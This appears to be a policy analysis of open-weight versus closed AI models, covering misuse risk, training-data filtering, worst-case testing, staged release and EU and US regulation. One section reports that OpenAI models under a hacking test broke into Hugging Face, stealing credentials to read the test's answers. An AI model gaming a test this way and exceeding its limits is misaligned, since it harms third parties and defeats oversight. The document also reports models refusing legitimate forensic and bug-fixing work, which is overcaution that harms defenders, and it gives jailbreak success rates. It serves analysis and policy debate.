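Preparation takes longer in biology. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. Eight months after OpenAI released its model, GPT-5, DeepSeek published V4 Pro, which the US government's testers judged to be about as capable overall. The testers did not show that it was equally good at biology, but society had roughly eight months to prepare for a model of similar overall capability that users could run without OpenAI's filters.

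A longer lag helps only if governments and companies use the time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling medicines and detecting outbreaks earlier. Bengio and colleagues found that such efforts were uneven and that few people had tested how well they work against AI-assisted attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting society from AI risks, which is little compared with what companies spend on training.

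Defenders can also stay ahead after an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, because by then they should have access to a newer closed model. This advantage depends on the newer model's owner letting them use it for defensive work.

### Misuse of closed models

Keeping weights private does not reliably prevent misuse. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025 update) found that skilled attackers could get past models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Banning people who keep trying makes this harder, but a determined attacker can open new accounts.

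A company may also choose weak safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that users of Grok, xAI's closed model built into the social network X, made about 3 million sexualised images of people in 11 days around the start of 2026. Roughly 23,000 appeared to show children. Many of those 23,000 would not meet the IWF's criteria for criminal material, so the number is not comparable with the IWF's figure of 8,029. Still, the case shows that a popular closed product can cause harm on a scale that private users of open models might struggle to match.

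However, xAI could restrict Grok for everybody once governments and the public objected, just as Anthropic could ban the hackers who used Claude. Closed models' safeguards often fail, but the company can notice the failure and correct it. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than what the makers of closed models sometimes suggest. How much this ability helps depends on whether the company looks for failures and whether it acts before the harm is done.

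### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems, starting with a dataset that contained malicious code. Over a weekend it stole login details and moved between several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team also used AI to investigate.

The team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the agent had done. They first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. But the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. Running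 the model themselves also kept the stolen login details and the attacker's data inside Hugging Face.

At first nobody outside OpenAI knew what kind of model had carried out the attack, and Hugging Face thought it might be an open-weight one. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own closed models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models were being run on a hacking test called ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to read the answers. OpenAI (2026) asked the security company CrowdStrike to help check its account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. An open model helped Hugging Face recover from the attack.

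Advocates of open models quickly took up the story. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

Sacks draws a broader conclusion than Hugging Face did. The company, which depends on the popularity of open models, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. That advice is sound for companies with suitable hardware and staff, but a small hospital is unlikely to have either.

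Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Some already reserve certain products for vetted organisations. But an investigator would still have to send sensitive logs to another company, and in this case one of the obvious suppliers was also the source of the attack.

Defenders need a model they control, but it doesn't always have to be the newest one. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in Britain's cybersecurity tests, and it was good enough to reconstruct the attack. An older open model might have done the same work more slowly. A delay of a few months in getting a newer model would hurt defenders more when they are trying to find unknown flaws before an attacker does.

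## Making an open release safer

Nobody can recall released weights, so a company has to do its safety work before publishing them. It can change what the model is able to do, or control when people get the weights and who gets them first.

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines accepts that trained refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model like its own Inkling. Users can remove them on purpose or weaken them by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites evidence that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken refusals, and that standard tests often miss this. Some refusals are weak from the start. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, according to NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to.

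Post-training mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a little more training can make the model use it again. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data, and filtered out documents on sensitive biology before training the others.

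The full filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. This step clears about 92% of documents at very little cost.
2. A small classifier examines the remaining documents and judges from context whether they contain sensitive material or ordinary biology. The team trained it on nearly 200,000 labelled documents.

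The second step matters because a blocklist alone is crude. In the last part of the training data, the blocklist flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. The team used the classifier only on that part, and only for some of the models. Otherwise they removed everything the blocklist flagged, so they probably discarded a lot of harmless science. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is less than $6,000, which a university or a non-profit could afford.

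The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though a safeguard added after training lowered scores further. Filtering did not noticeably reduce scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

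The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but their scores still did not reach the unfiltered model's level. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the best of these is circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons was enough to undo it, but had no effect on what the filtered models knew about the sensitive topics.

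Filtering also failed when the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models used it successfully, so a model that can search the web might find what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such a passage could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making the models worse at using these passages. But no combination of defences worked when the team both trained a model further and gave it the relevant text.

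Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents. A tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. The team also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics, but found no convincing evidence that it worked better than filtering alone.

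It is hard to say how much protection 10,000 steps gives in practice. Each of these attempts took only 17 hours on two chips, so someone could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless documents and questions they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise, though nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need. Filtering is therefore probably a bigger obstacle for an amateur than for a government laboratory.

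The models were also small. Inkling's pre-training used nearly 500 times as much compute, and Thinking Machines warns that a capable model may be able to work out what the filter removed. The tests also covered factual questions rather than the planning or troubleshooting that a real weapons project would involve.

O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. A fully open project such as Olmo, which publishes the larger pools from which it selects its training data, would have to withhold similar documents, so outsiders could no longer check everything it had discarded.

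### Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed material on cybersecurity from the training data of a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting security flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system, and gives a model three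 attempts at each. These are the scores that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. Allowing three attempts at each task also hides part of the effect. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance fell from 54% to 43%. The model remained good at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

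But the K3.1 Pro that people can download is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, even though Moonshot deliberately weakened it. The new training raised the score by 47.7 points over K3 with the data removal and would have raised it by 57.2 points without it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

One possible reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that understands how a program works may be able to find its weaknesses without having read about hacking. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model has to read somewhere. Moonshot's test cannot confirm this explanation, because the company may have missed some of the relevant data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training,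 so the model inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, never saw the filtered documents at any stage.

For the same reason, the lower score may not last as long under further training as the effect in *Deep Ignorance* did. The 9.5-point drop is the difference between two versions as Moonshot trained them. It does not measure how much work it would take to turn one into the other.

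The cuts kept K3.1 Pro's score below that of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which people could already download. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been the best open-weight model on this test. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot's principle therefore limits how fast open-weight models gain hacking skills but sets no ceiling on them, because it allows Moonshot to release a model with stronger hacking skills each time the closed models improve.

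### Testing the worst case

Because users can remove refusals, a test of the finished model is weak evidence of what people could do with the weights. Developers can get a better idea by testing a version that no longer refuses. They then compare its results with a fixed danger level, already available models, or both.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a skilled attacker might (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even these versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" risk in either field. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests,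 at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss without any special training. If anything, this comparison overstates what gpt-oss added, since an attacker could have improved the other models too. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's result is reassuring only to the extent that a model below o3 is safe to release. o3 did so well against expert virologists that a model rated "below High" could still be harmful. Outside scrutiny was also limited. The research group METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

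Thinking Machines ran a similar test on Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. It trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions were no more useful for these tasks than existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. None found that Inkling would add meaningfully to the risks from open-weight models already available.

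OpenAI's test was more demanding because OpenAI also tried to improve gpt-oss's dangerous skills, whereas Thinking Machines measured only what Inkling could already do once it stopped refusing. A lone criminal may be able to remove a model's refusals but not give it expert training, while a government might manage both. Test results are therefore useful only if developers say which attacker they had in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should describe these attackers in much more detail, so that others can question their assumptions and compare results between models.

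Even a thorough test shows only the minimum that a model can do. Someone outside the company may find a better way to train the model, or connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. For an open-weight model, the test result has to remain valid for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Comparisons with existing open-weight models measure only marginal risk, so they become easier to pass as other developers release stronger models. On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, a model that scores 81% is nearly 48 points ahead of Kimi K3, which came out in July, but no better than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. A developer that tests a model in the summer and finds it too dangerous could run the same test in the autumn, get the same score and conclude that the model is safe to release.

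The baseline for longer attacks has risen quickly too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored 0% on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench. Kimi K3 has since been much more reliable in extended sessions than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model only a month older. Kimi K3 kept track of where it was in an attack and recovered when an approach failed.

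A fixed limit avoids this problem, because a model's result doesn't depend on what other companies have released. OpenAI applied one to gpt-oss alongside its comparison with other models. Thinking Machines based its decision about Inkling only on such a comparison, but it says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, where there may be no similar open-weight model to compare them with.

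### Opening a model in stages

Developers can also delay releasing the weights while people prepare for them. Thinking Machines proposes gradually widening access to a single model, rather than publishing larger and larger versions as OpenAI did with GPT-2. At each step the developer would choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
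| Selected defenders | Use the model on the developer's servers | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers do |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the model on those servers | Build tools that detect or block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internal workings | Learn how its safeguards fail and what it could do at worst |
| The public | Use the model while the developer monitors it | Show how people try to misuse it |
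| Anyone | Download the weights | Let people run and change the model independently |

Thinking Machines does not treat these stages as a fixed sequence, and a model might never reach the last one. Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is an important intermediate step. It gives users more ways to misuse the model than asking it questions does, but the developer can still watch what they do and withdraw access. It can also produce useful defences. For example, the team that won a US government competition in AI security fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

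*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers based on how dangerous a model is. Most models would stay open to everyone, and those already released could remain available. If a model exceeded a set danger level but was still valuable to science, only approved researchers could download its weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to patients' data. Other researchers could use the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that prevents them from copying the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

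When approved researchers can download the files, a single leak turns restricted access into a full release, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox makes a leak less likely, but somebody has to fund and run it for as long as researchers need it.

### Who decides, and what if a rival goes first?

At present, the developer decides when to move to the next stage. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving on, how to allow for uncertainty, what would make it stop, or how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, the company can interpret "when the evidence supports it" to suit itself. A developer has a reason to extend the hosted-access stage if it earns money from it, or to shorten it if it needs new users.

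*Beyond the Binary* proposes that government AI safety institutes set the danger levels and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. International standards bodies could formalize these rules, but they work too slowly to keep up with new models. The institutes also have different priorities. Britain's focuses on the most capable models, for example, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications. A model that one institute would hold back could still be released in a country with a more permissive institute or none.

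Rivals can undermine even a well-run process, because one company's precautions do not bind the others. In May 2025, Anthropic released its closed model Opus 4 with extra protections against its use for making weapons. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 that month, and *Beyond the Binary* notes that the new version did better than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4.

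A simple calculation shows how little time one careful developer may gain. Suppose that n rivals are each working on a comparable open-weight model, and that each takes m months on average to release it. If the releases are independent and equally likely at any moment, the first one comes after an average of

m ÷ n

months. With five rivals and an average of six months, that is about five weeks. After that, a developer that continues with its stages loses users to the rival and prevents little misuse. It will be tempted to release its own weights at once, so the least cautious developer ends up setting the schedule for everybody.

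The delay may still be useful, because defenders who had early access may have fixed their most serious weaknesses by then, and a rival's model may lack some of the dangerous abilities. But staged release works worst when many independent companies can produce a strong model, which is the kind of market that open weights are supposed to create.

### How much control goes back to the developer

These measures differ in how much they weaken open models as a counterweight to the leading labs. Filtering the training data gives the developer no control over the model after release. Users still own their copies and can run them in private, though the model may be less useful for some legitimate work. A hospital that wants to check its software for flaws needs many of the skills that Moonshot tried to reduce. Filtering limits biologists somewhat less, because they can give the model the papers they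 want it to use.

Worst-case testing takes time and expertise but doesn't restrict what users can do with the released model. It could be a burden for non-profits and small companies, which cannot easily copy OpenAI's training methods or hire four outside testers. If such tests became a condition of release, large developers would find it much easier to comply. Public institutes could reduce this advantage by testing other developers' models for free.

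Staged and tiered release weakens the counterweight most. Until the weights come out, the developer can see what people ask, choose who gets access and cut them off. Thinking Machines argues that fine-tuning on its servers keeps most of the benefits of openness. That fairly describes the position of a company that wants to adapt a model to its own data, but not that of a dissident who needs privacy or a business that fears a decision in Washington could end its access. Vetting also favours organisations that the developer already knows. A large security firm can more easily prove that it is a legitimate defender than a small newspaper or an opposition group can.

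Releasing a model in stages also makes people who depend on downloaded weights wait longer. This delay is easier to justify for a model with new and dangerous skills than for one that mainly writes better reports.

A developer could limit its own power by announcing at the start when it will release the weights and what findings would justify a delay, and by letting an outside body judge whether testers had found them. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. Users knew they would not depend on Moonshot's servers for long, but defenders had only 12 days to prepare.

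## Restrictions, exemptions and public funding

Most of these precautions are voluntary, but governments can require them, ban some models or pay for others. The European Union regulates open models below a certain size more lightly than closed ones. The United States debated for much of 2026 whether to keep out Chinese open-weight models, and by late November it had restricted some uses but had not banned the models.

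### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including website owners' objections to data mining
- publish a summary of the training data

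Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts open models from the first two duties and from the need for a representative. Their developers still need a copyright policy and a data summary, which cover the topics open-weight developers tend to say least about. The European Commission's template for the summary calls for the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, which is far more than Thinking Machines Lab published about Inkling.

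To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or set limits based on the number of users. Olmo 3 and DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models should qualify. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open probably do not, because large companies need a separate agreement to use them commercially.

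The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP does. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

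Inkling, at about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is just over the threshold. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, is below it, although it scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which used 50 times the threshold. Training compute is easy to count before a model is finished, but it becomes a worse guide to ability as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Some of the duties also fit open models badly. A developer cannot see how people use downloaded weights, so it will miss many incidents, and protecting the weights from theft is unnecessary once anyone can download them for free.

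These rules are unlikely to burden people who adapt models. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Inkling, that would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the largest Olmo 3 model.

The main change in 2026 was that the Commission gained the power, on August 2, to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI but would not change the open-model exemption or the 10²⁵ threshold.

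### Washington before and after Kimi K3

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now. It thought the evidence on marginal risk was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

The Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration began withdrawing that rule in May, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left developers to decide whether to release a model. It also proposed improving the market for computing so that start-ups and academics would not have to sign long contracts with large cloud companies.

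Meanwhile, some officials were looking for ways to limit Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. Commerce also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models, and the White House considered letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared holding back innovation blocked all of these plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with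 Beijing.

The launch of Kimi K3 on July 16 revived the discussion within days. Officials tried to separate Chinese companies' conduct from open weights in general. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable but defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

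### The industry letter of July 24

Technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts on its website. It asks policymakers to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It accepts that published weights carry risks and are hard to trace, but argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

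OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list of signatories but joined within about a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Amazon joined later. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX.

Anthropic is the leading developer missing from the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' accusations that the company wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (*Responsibility follows control*). Absence from the list is weak evidence of opposition, since Ai2 and Thinking Machines Lab, which both publish weights, are also missing.

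Most signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models. Together AI, Fireworks and the large cloud companies earn money from hosting them, and DoorDash saves money by using Kimi. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would otherwise pay OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, because free models compete with its main product. But OpenAI risked little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to releasing a model. The letter also does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still support limits on Kimi.

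Anthropic also has an interest in a ban, since it would remove cheap competitors. David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting that. An Axios source said that leading labs or their allies brought the administration a new idea for a ban every few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Axios he had not taken part in any such conversation.

### What the government did

In August, the White House agreed on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

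Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was still considering a ban late that month. The New York Times reported that senior officials had debated sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley (The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*). The government chose narrower measures.

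| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Chinese developers | Zhipu is on it; the administration put off adding DeepSeek in June |
| Liability for hosts | American companies that host Chinese models | The White House considered and dropped it in 2025 |
| Procurement rules | Federal civilian agencies | Homeland Security ordered the removal of DeepSeek's products in October |
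| Disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | Officials were discussing it |
| Control of remote computing | Foreign data centres with Chinese customers | Commerce issued a rule in November |

The DeepSeek order covers both DeepSeek's own services and those that other companies build with its technology. Farrell (2026), in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*, reports that the department feared the products could identify users and send sensitive data to China. That is a strong reason to avoid DeepSeek's app, but a weaker reason to avoid running its weights on an American server, where the operator can block outside connections.

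The disclosure plan would make companies that use Chinese models say so on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). The government has also used an Alibaba model, which Reuters found on a federal website that lets people search proposed regulations.

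### Where a ban could work, and where copies defeat it

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), published in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), also in Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints, and suggests four to try.

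The US government could forbid an American company to publish a model, although the company might challenge the order as a limit on free speech. It cannot give the same order to Moonshot, a Chinese company. Axios' sources said that putting a lab on the Entity List would effectively cut off American access to its models, but Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a listing limits what Americans may supply to the firm. Zhipu's case supports Stout, because Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in even though Zhipu is on the list. Cautious companies might still avoid a listed developer.

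Restricting computing can slow a Chinese developer's next model, but it does not limit access to weights that are already public. The November rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users, and adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Kratsios had alleged that Moonshot used restricted chips in Thailand.

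A government could order Hugging Face to remove a model, but anyone with a copy can still share it. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit a second. Chinese sites such as ModelScope would also keep their copies. Hugging Face could recognise exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but any fine-tuning or compression changes the fingerprint.

A ban would have the most effect at cloud providers, at least for the largest models. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, and a company that openly sells access to it is easy to find. A customer who rents chips and installs the model privately is much harder to detect, unless the provider inspects what its customers run.

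Making hosts liable for breaches would deter large companies more than small ones. Suppose a host earns $5 million a year from a model and sees a 1% yearly chance of a breach that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a large cloud company would drop the model. A small host with $20 million in assets can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it would keep the model. The rule would therefore push customers away from the companies with the best security staff and towards hosts with few assets.

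When a restriction applies to users, the government can control what its own agencies buy and fine large companies that break the rule, but it has no practical way to find a small model on somebody's laptop. Even a company that wants to comply may not know that a supplier's product contains a renamed Chinese model.

A ban could therefore keep most American businesses from openly using Kimi, but it would have much less effect on criminals, foreign governments and careful individuals. In July, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Tom's Hardware) also warned that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

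### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can argue that even an imperfect ban would reduce risk. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* compares restricting these models to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals still get guns. If each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a ban that cut the number of people with access from a million to 100,000 would lower the chance of at least one disaster from 63% to about 10%. The chance would fall by less if the most dangerous people were also the most determined to find a copy.

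The need to act early strengthens this argument, because if a government waits for proof of serious harm, the model that caused it will stay in circulation. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China warned that the time to prepare was shrinking. In September, an American lab had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees also say that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. They cite public reports that an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

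The committees' other argument is about dependence. American phone companies kept buying cheap equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio mast because companies can rename it and build it into other products. Moonshot's tighter licence for K3 suggests that dependence can become expensive.

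I would separate these arguments because they lead to different policies. The first applies to any dangerous open model, including an American one, while the second applies only to foreign suppliers. The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect. Replacing Huawei's equipment requires work on thousands of masts, whereas a business can often switch models by changing some software and repeating its tests, though this may take months. An American ban would not have stopped an attacker abroad from downloading DeepSeek's weights in China.

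### The case against

Lambert and Xu argued in June, four weeks before Kimi K3, that banning open-source AI would be a mistake. Their best evidence is the order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's most advanced models. If a government can withdraw closed models overnight, a ban on open ones would remove the only alternative it cannot withdraw.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues on economic grounds that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and that American barriers to Chinese electric cars have raised prices. It also argues that open weights let anyone build specialised software around a model, while a closed developer will build only a few such products itself.

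An effective ban would considerably disadvantage American users. Based on figures for early December, those who obeyed it would go from three months behind closed models to about six. Defenders would also lose tools such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face has used.

These are good arguments against banning models because of their nationality or because their weights are public, but they are weaker against restricting a particular model that tests show to be unusually dangerous. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes to allow a model from any country into the American market if it passes tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Testing would not require Chinese developers' cooperation, because government testers can download the weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But failing the tests would mainly keep a model out of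 legitimate businesses, since its weights would already be public.

### China could restrict exports itself

China's government has mostly encouraged open release. The House committees say that China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds and subsidised computing help developers keep operating despite heavy losses. Researchers at a state academy described the strategy as combining cheap exports with ties that are hard to break. This is good evidence of what some officials want, but Moonshot and Alibaba also have commercial reasons to publish weights.

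Beijing may be reconsidering the open release of Chinese models. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. The House committees cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Beijing could use its existing catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. It added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok.

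Such a rule would be easier to enforce than an American ban, because the developers are in China, where the government could stop them before they published anything. Existing copies of Kimi and Qwen would remain, but users abroad would lose their main source of better open-weight models.

### Paying for American open models

The United States could pay for its own open-weight models if Chinese ones are too risky or might stop being released. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The House committees also recommend building an American alternative. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of foreign adversaries' models (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge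 in open-source AI race* (2026)), but promotion alone would not fund the training of new models. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, called the bill a sign of American anxiety.

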